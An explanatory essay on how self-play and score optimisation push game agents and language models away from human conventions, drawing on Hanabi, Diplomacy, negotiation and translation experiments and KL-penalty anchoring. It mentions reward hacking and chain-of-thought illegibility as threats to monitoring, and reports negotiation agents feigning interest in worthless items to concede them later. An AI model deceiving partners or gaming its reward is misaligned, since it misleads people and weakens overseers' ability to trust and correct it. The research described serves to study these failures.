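# Self-play convention drift as an analogy for language models leaving human norms

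## The argument from self-play in games to language models

Self-play trains a game-playing program by having copies of it play every role in the game. The program plays, shifts its choices toward those that scored well, and plays again with the improved copies as its partners or opponents. It doesn't need any record of human play. The method has produced programs stronger than any person at chess and Go. In games that reward cooperation, a well-known weakness of self-play is that the copies settle on habits that work among themselves but that a human partner cannot follow.

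Some researchers see this weakness as a small-scale version of a larger one. They worry that a language model trained hard enough to maximize a score will move away from ways of writing and acting that people can interpret, for much the same reason that a card-playing program learns to give hints no human would give. Different people contributed different steps of the argument, which takes a little game theory and one formula to follow.

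A policy is the rule, produced by training, that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. A convention is a pattern of behaviour, such as driving on the left, that works because others follow it too, though another pattern would have worked as well.

### Why self-play is safe in chess

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. If self-play converges in such a game, it converges to an equilibrium, meaning a pair of policies from which neither player can raise their expected score by switching alone. Since player B can't gain by switching, B can't lower player A's expected score by switching either. A can therefore keep the same policy against any opponent and expect at least the equilibrium result. Game theorists call such a policy a minimax strategy.

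Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, state the guarantee with its proviso: in a balanced game, one that favours neither seat, a player with a minimax strategy does not lose in expectation, whoever the opponent is. They credit this fact for the success of self-play without human data in chess, Go and poker. Rock-paper-scissors is the smallest case. A player who picks each option a third of the time breaks even on average against a child or a champion. (The same player also only breaks even against someone who always picks rock. The guarantee covers not losing and nothing more.)

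Every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game consists of minimax strategies. So if two separate training runs each reach an equilibrium, player A's strategy from one run can play against player B's strategy from the other, and each will get the same expected payoff as against the opponent it trained with.

The middle step fails in cooperative games. When A and B share a score, anything B does that lowers B's score lowers A's too. At equilibrium, B still has no reason to switch policies, but a stranger who trained elsewhere already has a different policy, and nothing limits how much that lowers A's score. Bakhtin and colleagues add that in games involving cooperation, self-play alone guarantees nothing about play with humans, even with infinite compute and memory.

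### Five signals for five meanings

In a two-player game, a speaker sees one of five equally likely meanings and sends one of five signals. The listener sees only the signal and picks a meaning. Both score 1 if the listener is right and 0 otherwise.

A perfect code gives each meaning its own signal. There are five choices of signal for the first meaning, four for the second and so on, so there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 perfect codes, all of which score exactly 1. The signals have no prior meaning, so chance early in training determines which code a run ends with, and we can treat each code as equally likely.

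If the speaker from one run is paired with the listener from another, they share the whole code with probability 1/120. The chance that both runs attached a given signal to the same meaning is 1/5, so on average the pair understands one signal in five, which is what a listener would score by guessing. Most pairs agree on at most one signal, since 44 of the 120 ways the second code can relate to the first match on none and 45 match on exactly one. More training would not help, because both runs already have the maximum score.

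A human speaker is in the same position as the second run. If people use one of the 120 codes, a program trained by self-play has a 1 in 120 chance of learning it.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use an even simpler game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers, and both earn a point if they choose the same one. They can do no better than pick at random, which gives them a one in ten chance of matching. The researchers then change one lever so that it pays 0.9 instead of 1. Strangers should now choose that lever because it is the only one that stands out, and it earns them 0.9, against about 0.11 for a guess among the other nine. In self-play, copies that train together can always agree on a lever that pays 1, so training for the highest score rules out the lever that strangers could find.

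Pairing agents from separate training runs in this way is called cross-play, and Hu and colleagues use it as an easy substitute for tests with people. They reason that if agents from two runs of the same method cannot work together, neither is likely to work with a human. They tested this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. Agents from one self-play method averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with the partner they had trained with, but only 2.52 with partners from runs that used other random seeds or network designs. In one such pair, each agent had learned a code that worked well with its training partner, but a colour hint that meant "discard your first card" in the sender's code meant "play your second card" in the receiver's.

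### Conventions as equilibria

The general form of the argument comes from *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018). The paper defines a convention as one of several possible equilibria in a coordination game, and calls two conventions incompatible if combining half of one with half of the other does not produce an equilibrium. An agent that will join an existing group has to learn that group's equilibrium. Self-play finds an equilibrium, but nothing steers it toward the group's. The paper's example is a self-driving car that learns in simulation to avoid every crash, then drives on the wrong side of the road in the society it enters.

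They tested this in three small worlds. In the first, ten agents crossed a grid to reach goals and lost points for collisions. Twenty training runs produced two incompatible conventions, keep left and keep right. The second was a signalling game with 20 symbols for three landmarks, which allows at least 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 incompatible codes, and separately trained pairs could not communicate. The third was a stag hunt, in which two agents earn more by hunting together than by foraging alone, but a lone hunter earns nothing from the stag. Hunting together was the better convention, but no self-play run learned it, because hunting earns little early in training, while the partner is still clumsy.

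To fix this, they added a little imitation to self-play. In the traffic game, 20 observed actions, two for each agent, were enough to steer training to the correct side of the road, though far too few to learn to drive from. The results concern the choice among conventions. They do not yet involve people, since the "society" in these experiments consisted of other trained agents.

People often pair this argument with a later example from Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), who write in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that a self-driving car at a four-way stop should conform to human conventions and not to its own self-play solution. They cite Lerer and Peysakhovich for the point but use their own wording for the four-way stop.

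### Paying for distance from human behaviour

The simplest way to get human conventions is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict what people did in recorded examples, but it tends to produce weak players. Jacob and colleagues describe a chess engine trained to predict players rated 1900 to 1999 that appeared to play below the average of that band in all but very fast games. Researchers therefore look for a compromise by maximising the score minus a penalty for moving away from the human-imitating policy.

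The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same actions,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

It is zero when the two are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose two cars reach a junction together, and recorded human drivers let the car on the right go first in 90% of such ties. A policy that lets each car go first half the time has a KL divergence from the human record of 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.37 nats. With the original order, the divergence is 0.11 nats for a policy that always lets the car on the right go first and 2.30 nats for one that always lets the car on the left go first.

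The general penalised objective is then

$$\text{expected score}\;-\;\text{coefficient}\times D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{reference}).$$

Game papers write the penalty coefficient as λ and call the reference an anchor policy, while language-model papers write β and call it a reference model. At the junction, if "always right" and "always left" score equally well, any coefficient above zero favours "always right", the human habit. If "always left" earned one extra point per encounter, the coefficient would have to exceed about 0.46 to keep "always right" ahead.

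Jacob et al. and Bakhtin et al. both use this form in piKL, a family of search methods, with a behavioural-cloning policy as the anchor. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt et al., 2026) also uses a KL penalty, for simulated driving, but puts the anchor first and the policy second.

### The premises

With these pieces in hand, the argument about games fits in four lines.

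1. The score is indifferent among many behaviours: a large set of them earns equally well.
2. Human behaviour is a small subset of that set.
3. Nothing in the score selects the human subset.
4. So optimisation for the score leaves human behaviour, unless something anchors it there.

In the signalling game, the set contains 120 conventions, only one of which is human, and a run without an anchor misses that one 119 times in 120. Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the second premise with language. They write that there may be arbitrarily many conventions for cooperating, of which humans may use only a few, and that an agent trained from scratch in a game with free-form communication would almost certainly not arrive at English.

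Cornelisse and colleagues give the most recent statement of the third premise, and they blame an underspecified reward. Their simulated cars earn +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. They point out that an agent with only that kind of goal may learn to drive in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side. Designers can repair the reward by hand, adding terms until the driving looks right. Cornelisse and colleagues cite GIGAFLOW, an earlier self-play driving system that needed nine separately tuned reward terms.

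"Leaves" in the fourth line covers both a policy that starts from random play and never enters the human subset, and one that starts from human imitation and moves out of it. The second case is closer to language models, which begin by learning from human text. Bakhtin and colleagues report that in Diplomacy, a board game of alliances, self-play that began from a human-imitation policy still departed from human-compatible play.

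### The step to language models

The four premises concern a score and the behaviours that earn it, and none of them involves a partner or copies of anything. The argument can therefore extend from self-play to the training of a single language model. The claim is that this training meets the same premises.

A language model is also a policy, because it assigns probabilities to possible responses given a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce responses that the reward model rates highly. Most versions subtract a KL penalty from the reward when the language model diverges from a fixed earlier model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.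 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the penalty keeps the model near the region where language quality is known to be reasonable. The idea is older than the name RLHF, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) traces it to work on "conservative fine-tuning" and "KL-control" from 2017 and 2019.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check, such as running a program or comparing the final answer with a known one. The first premise is easiest to see in RLVR. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, the working text before its answer, and if the check covers only the answer, every chain of thought that leads to the right answer gets the same reward. Readable English is a small part of what the model could write there, and the check does not favor it. In that case, only the model's starting point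 in human text and any penalty the developer applies keep the chain of thought close to readable English.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that when models were trained with pretraining followed by RLHF, nearly all the pressure on them came from data that humans had written or judged. Training on outcomes doesn't rely on such data in the same way, and they say it might no longer reward legibility, especially if developers scale it up a great deal. They also argue that pretraining gives models a strong tendency to use words as people do, so humans can by default understand the reasoning of current models.

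Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023) make the link to RLHF in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*. They describe four problems as inherent to RLHF: language drift, in which a model's text moves away from human usage; the alignment tax, a loss of general ability after fine-tuning; reward-model over-optimisation, in which the learned reward rises without a matching gain in what people prefer; and reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a proxy without doing the intended task. In the extreme case, they write, models earn high reward with text that no human can understand. Researchers had studied language drift mostly in agents that talk to one another or translate through an intermediate language. By grouping it with over-optimisation, Noukhovitch and colleagues treat the codes those agents develop and the failures of a chatbot trained on human preferences as one phenomenon,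 with the KL penalty as the standard remedy.

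## What happened in games, with and without a human anchor

Hu and colleagues trained a deliberately mixed group of twelve Hanabi agents, three with each of four network designs, and paired every agent with every other. Their average cross-play score was 2.52 out of 25, the starkest number in the case from games. Cross-play scores can be much higher when the agents differ less. A self-play agent that two of the same researchers published in 2019 scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in random seed. Training choices that have nothing to do with people also affect cross-play. When the networks also had to predict, as a side task, whether a card was playable or safe to discard, the mixed group's score rose from 2.52 to 17.65.

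Agents from separate self-play runs sometimes play well together, but that did not make them good partners for people. Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, and had each of them play one game with the 2019 agent. These pairs averaged 9.15 points. A team loses a life whenever someone plays a card out of order, and in 85% of the games the pair lost all three lives, which ends the game. Ordinary human mistakes must explain some of these poor results, but another agent did much better with the same 20 people.

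The 2019 agent failed differently from the agents in the signalling game, where separate runs almost never learned the same code. Its training method led to similar habits from one seed to the next, but people still could not work with it. Poor cross-play is therefore a good warning that an agent will fail with humans, but good cross-play is weak evidence that it will succeed.

### Relabelling the colours

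The agent that did better came from Other-Play, a training method that Hu and colleagues designed to work without human data. It relies on a symmetry in Hanabi, where swapping the names of the five colours throughout the deck leaves the game unchanged. Other-Play shuffles the colour names separately for each player at the start of every training game. If one agent starts using a blue hint to mean "play your second card", its partner sees that hint as blue only one time in five, so the code mostly fails, the score drops, and training removes the habit.

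Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies that maximises $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$, the expected score when the two play together. Other-Play maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\;J\big(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)\big),$$

where Φ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged (120 of them for five colours) and φ(π²) is the partner's policy after one such relabelling, drawn at random. In the lever game, this objective picks the lever that pays 0.9, because it is the only one that keeps its identity when the others swap places.

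Other-Play raised the mixed group's cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when combined with the side task. Scores with training partners barely changed. With the club members, the best Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points (standard error 1.23), against 9.15 for the self-play agent. It lost all three lives in 45% of games. Different people played the same 20 decks with each agent, and the Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 decks, lower on three and the same on two.

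Hu and colleagues say that the agent used colour hints mostly to tell a partner to save a card or, together with a later hint, to clear up an ambiguity. They describe this as untypical of experienced human players but easy to understand. Behaviour can thus be easy to understand without being human-like, which matters for any argument that treats the two as the same.

Other-Play removes only conventions that depend on a symmetry the designer has listed. One Other-Play agent learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a code that stays the same however the colours are relabelled. The gains also shrink with more players. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, Other-Play agents averaged 23.98 with copies of themselves, 17.36 when all three came from different training runs, and 12.18 in mixed teams with Clone Bot, which imitates human players.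 Agents trained by the paper's own method, which in its simplest form uses no conventions, did better with Clone Bot.

In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing only the random seed understates how much two independent developers' agents would differ. They studied Other-Play in Yokai, a cooperative game that researchers have proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. They made 22 versions of the training code, which differed in details such as network depth and learning-rate schedule, and trained eight agents with each. They then dropped 11 versions whose agents scored too low even with their own training partners. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. This suggests that changing the seed is an adequate test, at least for this game and method. Wolski and colleagues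 still describe arbitrary conventions as the typical product of standard training methods for cooperating agents.

### Diplomacy without messages

Diplomacy offers the closest comparison between agents with and without a human anchor. Unlike Hanabi, where players share a single score, it mixes cooperation with competition. Seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 wins outright. All players write orders for their units at the same time and reveal them together. A unit can hold its place, move, carry an army across water, or support another unit's order, even if that unit belongs to another player. In the no-press version, players exchange no messages, so they can signal only through their orders.

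Conventions matter for support orders, which have no effect unless they exactly match what the supported unit does. Two players who want to attack a third need to coordinate on which of them attacks, which supports, and where. Several choices may work equally well, but a player who habitually makes a different one from everyone else will keep failing to match the other players' orders.

If nobody reaches 18 centres, each player's score is the square of their centre count divided by the sum of all the players' squares. Players who finish with 16, 12 and 6 centres get about 59%, 33% and 8%. Seven equally good players each average one seventh, or 14.3%.

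### DORA, trained from nothing

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play, starting from random networks. On each turn, one network generates a few dozen plausible sets of orders for every player, out of what may be more than 10²⁰ legal ones. A second network estimates how well each player would stand after any combination of these orders. A search algorithm looks for an approximate equilibrium among them, and DORA samples its orders from that equilibrium. Training adjusts both networks toward the search results. Another step makes small changes to good orders and keeps the improvements, so DORA can find moves the first network would not have generated.

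The researchers also ran DORA on a two-player version, France against Austria, with the same map and the same kinds of order. Five top players of that version, including the one ranked first, played 26 games against it, and DORA averaged 78% after a correction for luck. Neither side has anyone to cooperate with, and self-play from scratch was enough to beat the best humans. (It had not reached an exact equilibrium. An opponent trained specifically to exploit DORA beat it in 90.5% of games.)

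The results were different with seven players. One DORA agent playing against six copies of SearchBot, a strong earlier agent built from human data, scored 11.0%. One SearchBot playing against six DORA agents scored 1.1%. DORA seems to play well within a set of habits that outsiders don't share. If it were simply a weak player, SearchBot would have done well against six copies of it.

A second DORA run, trained with the same method but a different random seed, gives more direct evidence. If the two runs had learned compatible play, one copy of either should have scored about 14.3% against six copies of the other. They scored 7.5% and 3.2%, with standard errors of 1.0 and 0.7. This matches the Hanabi result, in a much larger game.

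Self-play has also succeeded in six-player poker, where players have little reason to cooperate, so having more than two players does not by itself cause the trouble. Skill can also outweigh unfamiliar habits when opponents are weak, and DORA did not fail against every human-like opponent. It scored 22.8% among six copies of DipNet, a weaker agent that imitates human moves without search.

### A human start without an anchor

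DNVI resembles a language model more closely than DORA does. It learns in much the same way as DORA, but its networks start out as imitations of human players. Nothing in the training that follows keeps its play close to human play.

In 2022 Bakhtin and colleagues tracked how closely each agent's policy matched human play during training. Using about 630 human games that the imitation network had not seen, they counted how often the agent's most probable order was the one the human had given. Both DNVI and DORA diverged from human play as training went on. Jacob and colleagues tested finished agents on a different set of 226 games, where DORA predicted 29.1% of human orders. A variant of DNVI predicted 37.8%, which they also count as poor. That variant drifted even though a fixed human-imitation network had supplied all its candidate moves during self-play.

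The human start still had a lasting effect on strength. The same variant scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, more than three times DORA's result, but only 3.2% against six DORA agents. Training from human play led to a different equilibrium than training from a random start, and a much better one for playing human-like opponents. "Drift" here means that the agent became less predictable from human records, not that it ended up as far from human play as an agent that had never seen any.

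In 2019, researchers applied reinforcement learning to DipNet, and cooperation broke down, according to Jacob and colleagues. The resulting agent played better among other self-play agents but worse among agents that imitated humans.

### When search makes play more human

Optimisation does not always move an agent away from human play. Jacob and colleagues took networks that imitate human players and added search, which tries out moves and replies before choosing. For chess and Go they used Monte Carlo tree search, a standard method that already pulls its choice toward the policy it starts from, which here is the imitation network. One constant sets the strength of that pull, so the program plays like the imitation network when the constant is large and picks whatever the search rates highest when it is small.

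The figures below are the percentages of positions in which the program's first choice matched the human's move. The search ran 50 trials per move.

| Players to predict | No search | Pull 10 | Pull 5 | Pull 2 | Pull 1 | Pull 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100–1199 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated 1500–1599 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
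| Chess, rated 1900–1999 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

For Maia1900, the chess network trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, accuracy at predicting human moves rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. The gain is small, but the standard error is only about 0.1 points. Playing strength rose far more. Most settings improved both strength and prediction, and some beat the plain imitation network in over 90% of games while still predicting human moves better.

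Jacob and colleagues suggest that this is because strong players also look ahead. A network trained to predict the next move without search misses some of that planning, and adding a little search recovers it. This would explain why the benefit of search grows with the players' rating and why a weaker pull best predicts stronger players. When the pull is too weak, accuracy falls below that of the plain network in every row of the table.

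Results were similar in no-press Diplomacy with piKL, a search method with an explicit KL penalty for departing from a human imitation policy. With the penalty weight λ at 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as well as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it was stronger and more human-like than search with no penalty.

The chess and Go results are relevant to the claim that optimising for a score moves play away from human behaviour, but not to conventions, because players in those games have no partner to coordinate with. Human players also try to score well, and a model trained to imitate them copies them imperfectly, so optimisation can at first bring the model closer to good human play and only later move it away.

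### How Diplodocus models the other players

The agents in these piKL experiments searched only during play, using networks trained on human games. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues also built the penalty into self-play training. They called the agent Diplodocus and the search method DiL-piKL, for "distributional lambda piKL".

Plain piKL gives every player the same λ. DiL-piKL treats each player as one of several types, from those who stick closely to human habits (high λ) to those who will drop a habit for a small advantage (low λ). The agent doesn't know which type it faces, so on every round of its search it draws a λ for each player, works out how a player of that type would respond to the others' orders so far, and samples an order from the result. Over many rounds it settles on a plan that suits the whole mixture of types.

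During matches, the possible values of λ are 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, all equally likely, and the agent chooses its own orders with λ fixed at 0.0001. The values are higher only on the first turn, when they range from 0.01 to about 0.32 and the agent uses 0.01 for its own orders, so that its openings are as varied as those of human players.

At 0.0001, the piKL objective makes an order that adds a tenth of a percentage point to the expected score as attractive as one that humans choose about 22,000 times as often. At 0.1, the same gain offsets only about a 1% difference in how often humans choose an order. Diplodocus therefore models many of the other players as behaving like people, while it mostly chooses what scores best against them.

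Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions of Diplodocus. Diplodocus-Low learned from games in which every seat drew its λ from the values 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High from games that used 0.01 and 0.1. Both started from networks trained to imitate players in roughly 46,000 online games. For comparison, the team trained BRBot (short for "best response") in games where one seat had no penalty for departing from the imitation policy and the other six stayed very close to it. BRBot therefore learned to beat imitations of human players without having to play like them.

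### Scores among programs and among people

The team first tested each agent in 1,000 games whose seats it filled at random from a pool of eight other programs and the agent itself. The tournament with humans came afterwards. Bakhtin and colleagues give these average scores, with one standard error:

| Agent | Start | Training | Among programs | Among humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Human imitation | All seats anchored, λ of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 29% ± 1 | 26% ± 4 |
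| Diplodocus-High | Human imitation | All seats anchored, λ of 0.01 or 0.1 | 28% ± 1 | 27% ± 4 |
| DNVI-NPU | Human imitation | No penalty, but candidate moves from a fixed imitation network | 20% ± 1 | Not entered |
| BRBot | Human imitation | No penalty on its own seat, human clones in the rest | 18% ± 1 | 23% ± 4 |
| DNVI | Human imitation | No penalty | 15% ± 1 | Not entered |
| DORA | Random | No penalty | 13% ± 1 | 13% ± 3 |

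The pool of programs somewhat favoured Diplodocus, because all eight drew on imitation of human players and five used DiL-piKL themselves. The scores among programs are precise, but they measure success against programs that stand in for human players, and the same team had built most of these on the same assumptions.

The tournament is the better test of those assumptions. The organisers recruited 62 people from Diplomacy mailing lists and a website for online play, and ran 200 games. Each game had six people and one program, and each of four programs played 50 games. The players knew that one opponent was a program but not which one. They received an hourly wage instead of prizes, which gave them less reason to collude.

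Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, Diplodocus-High had the highest Elo, a rating that accounts for the strength of opponents. Diplodocus-Low ranked third, BRBot sixth and DORA 32nd. The top human ranked second and averaged 25% over 13 games. Two people had higher averages than either Diplodocus agent, but one played only two games and the other only one.

Each agent played 50 games, so luck could have affected the scores considerably. The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three times its standard error, so it is probably real. The four-point gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is smaller than its standard error and could easily be chance. Bakhtin and colleagues say the tournament does not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or clearly better than BRBot.

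The outside contractor also ended roughly the first 80 tournament games, two fifths of the total, artificially early before the researchers noticed. Games were meant to end at random, with a 20% chance at the start of each game year from 1909 to 1912 and 40% after that, and the agents had trained for that schedule. It is unclear how the mistake affected each agent, and the standard errors do not account for it.

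DORA's 13% is only slightly below the 14.3% of an average player. A Diplomacy player who cooperates badly can still defend well and profit from conflicts between other players, whereas Hanabi partners who misread each other lose the game together. The tournament therefore supports a modest version of the claim about self-play. Without human data, an agent that could beat top players one against one was an ordinary player in a game that rewards cooperation.

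Three expert players each reviewed seven tournament games per agent without knowing which program had played. All of them picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the most human-like, though they disagreed on which one, and one expert called Diplodocus-Low very weak. Two of the three found Diplodocus-High the most human-like, and one of those two called it "A boring human, but a human nonetheless." All three faulted DORA's cooperation. One thought that it tried to cooperate but misjudged what humans were likely to do, and that it did not allow for players who take revenge even when it hurts them.

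### Where the human data did its work

The penalty for departing from human play hardly restrained Diplodocus's moves in matches, because its weight, λ, was 0.0001 after the first turn. Human play influenced the agent mainly in other ways.

Diplodocus searches among up to 30 candidate moves per player. The network that proposes them had learned from both strongly and weakly anchored play, so the candidates were always likely to include human-like orders. DNVI-NPU, which took its candidates from a fixed human-imitation network during training, scored 20% in games among programs, compared with 15% for DNVI. Neither used an anchoring penalty, which suggests that the choice of candidates can matter on its own.

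The agents' value networks, which estimate how good a position is, also differed. A position's value depends on what everyone does next, and in DORA's training the other players were always copies of DORA. It might therefore rate a position as safe because a copy would send the right support. Diplodocus learned its values from games in which simulated players, some more human-like than others, continued from each position. These players also blundered less than plain imitations of humans do. Bakhtin and colleagues say this helped the agent judge positions that require accurate play, such as a defensive line that holds only if nobody makes a mistake.

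Bakhtin and colleagues tested whether anchored search during matches would have been enough without anchored self-play in training. Adding this search, DiL-piKL, to networks that had learned only from human games improved the score in games among programs slightly at best. Adding it to networks from anchored self-play made a large difference. They attribute the agent's success to modelling a range of human-like players while playing strongly itself, and to learning position values on that basis.

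The experiments do not fully separate these causes from the penalty on the agent's own moves. During training all seven seats drew λ from the same values, so the agent and its opponents were both penalised. BRBot comes closest to isolating the effect. It trained without a penalty against human clones, and it scored ten points more than DORA in games with people, a difference of about two standard errors. In games among programs, though, it scored ten points less than Diplodocus-High. Its training partners may explain this weakness, because an agent that practises only against plain clones can learn to rely on blunders that real players seldom make.

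Hanabi and Diplomacy give good support to the claim that self-play without human data settles on habits outsiders can't follow. The DNVI results show that starting from human play slows or redirects this drift without stopping it. The evidence that penalizing an agent's own output brings it back to human conventions is weaker. In Diplomacy, training an agent among players who behaved somewhat like people worked best.

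Human-anchored self-play has since spread beyond board games, for example to simulated driving (Cornelisse and colleagues, 2026). The step closest to language models came earlier, in November 2022, when Meta's researchers described Cicero in *Science*. Cicero played full Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in private messages before each turn. A planner related to piKL chose Cicero's moves and predicted the other players' moves, and a language model trained on human players' messages wrote English messages to fit the plan. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero averaged more than twice the score of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

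Cicero's messages stayed in English because its language model learned to write by imitating people. The researchers used reinforcement learning for the strategy but did not train the wording on game results, so Cicero does not show whether the messages would have stayed in English under that kind of training.

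## Language agents trained only with each other

Between 2017 and 2020, several research groups tried the approach that Cicero's designers later avoided. They taught networks English from human examples, had them practise a task with another network, and adjusted their wording according to the result. The networks were tiny by present standards and the technology is now obsolete, but these experiments are still the closest parallel in human language to DNVI, the Diplomacy agent that started from human play and had no anchor.

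### Haggling over books, hats and balls

For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 text negotiations between pairs of people. Each pair had to divide a set of five to seven books, hats and balls. The full set was worth 10 points to each person, but the two valued the items differently and could not see each other's values. After exchanging messages, each person recorded the deal, and both scored zero if their records conflicted.

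A network that learned to imitate these conversations wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. The researchers then had it practise against a frozen copy of itself and rewarded it for the points it won. They froze the copy because, they write, updating both agents had led to divergence from human language. Later papers on language drift cite this remark as early evidence, but it is one sentence with no supporting measurements.

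The language changed only slightly when Lewis and colleagues froze the partner and followed every four rounds of reinforcement learning with one of imitation. The model's perplexity on human messages, which is roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing among at each step, rose from 5.47 to 5.86. They point out that this could reflect different bargaining decisions as much as worse English.

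Bargaining changed far more. The trained agent averaged 7.1 points against the imitation network, which scored about 5.4 against itself. With people, the trained agent averaged 4.3 points, slightly less than the imitation network's 4.7, and 67% of its negotiations ended in a deal, compared with 77% for the imitation network. It tended to keep rephrasing the same demand until the imitation network accepted it, but people sometimes walked away. BRBot may have had a similar weakness in Diplomacy.

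A stronger version also simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing each message. It outscored its human partners by 4.6 to 4.2, though only 57% of its negotiations ended in a deal. Lewis and colleagues also found a change in conduct that didn't affect the agents' English. In many cases, agents feigned interest in a worthless item so that they could concede it later.

### English as the middle language

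In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) measured drift using translation through an intermediate language, because each message then had a known correct meaning. One agent reads a French sentence and writes an English message. A second agent reads only that message and writes a German translation. The first agent's reward is the log-probability that the second gives to the correct German sentence. The second agent also keeps learning, so it can adapt to whatever the messages become.

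Both agents first learned to translate from transcripts of talks, then played the game with captions from a set of 30,000 photographs. Each caption also exists in English, so the researchers could compare the messages with what a person would have written. They used BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a reference. They measured drift by the fall in the English score and success at the task by the rise in the German score.

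| Training during the game | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| English-to-German agent only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents, task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with a picture score added | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, with a language-model score added | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with both scores added | 23.65 | 27.87 |

With only the task to reward them, the agents lost more than half of their English score while their German improved by eight points. One message about an old man in a black jacket began "a old teaching black watching" and then repeated the word "table" to the end. The partner still produced the German for "man". (The researchers had already capped the length of messages, because without a cap the agents kept repeating words.)

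The agents that stayed closest to English also translated best into German, so the unconstrained pair had drifted from English to a code that worked less well. This differs a little from the signalling game, where all 120 codes are equally good and the one the agents settle on is a matter of chance. Here training favoured whatever small changes raised the reward at the time, and these led away from English even though better solutions were close to it.

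### Why fluent messages lost their meaning

The two added scores in the table enter the reward as separate terms:

$$R=\ln p_B(\text{German}\mid m)+\beta_{LM}\ln p_{LM}(m)+\beta_G\ln p_G(\text{picture}\mid m),$$

where *m* is the English message and the β's are weights. The language-model term depends on the message alone. It contains neither the French sentence nor the picture, so any two equally probable English sentences earn the same bonus, whether or not they mean what the French means. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up case in which an agent conveys "two elephants and a lion" by sending a grammatical sentence about democracy.

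The researchers measured how often a word in the human English translation also appeared in the agent's message. Adding the language-model score raised this rate from 22% to 55% for the word "to" but only from 38% to 39% for nouns, and lowered it from 32% to 21% for adjectives. In the jacket example, the message became nearly grammatical but lost the word "black". The score favours common words, and the words that carry most of the meaning are often rarer.

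For the picture term, a separate network scored how well the message matched the photograph that the caption describes. A message matches less well if it leaves out the jacket's colour or uses a word in a new sense. With both terms, the figure for adjectives recovered to 33%, and the message again described the jacket as black.

Pictures alone, however, raised the English score only from 12.38 to 14.20, and combining them with a language model worked best. The choice of language model also mattered. The one in the table was trained on Wikipedia articles, and replacing it with one trained on image captions raised the English score to 25.05 without pictures, a larger gain than the pictures added. Training on what people say in a particular setting seems to have provided much of the benefit expected from grounding in the world.

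### Grammar, word meaning and private understandings

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguishes three ways a message can drift. In structural drift, the grammar breaks down. One of the paper's agents produced "it is camping camping" and went on repeating the last word. In semantic drift, a word acquires a new meaning. Another agent used "tree" for the ground, and a pair in Lee and colleagues' game wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human version had "child". In pragmatic drift, the sentence is grammatical and true, but the two agents take it to convey something an outsider would not.

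The task was a guessing game with cartoon scenes of two children, Mike and Jenny. A speaker saw two pictures and described one of them. A listener read the description and guessed which picture it described, and both were rewarded if the guess was right. The speaker and listener trained together. Afterwards, people took the listener's place and gave 400 answers for each speaker. The figures are the percentage of correct answers on difficult pairs of pictures, where guessing at random gives 50%.

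| Speaker | With its trained listener | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Invented a code from scratch | 98 | 50 |
| Captioner, no training on the task | 77 | 78 |
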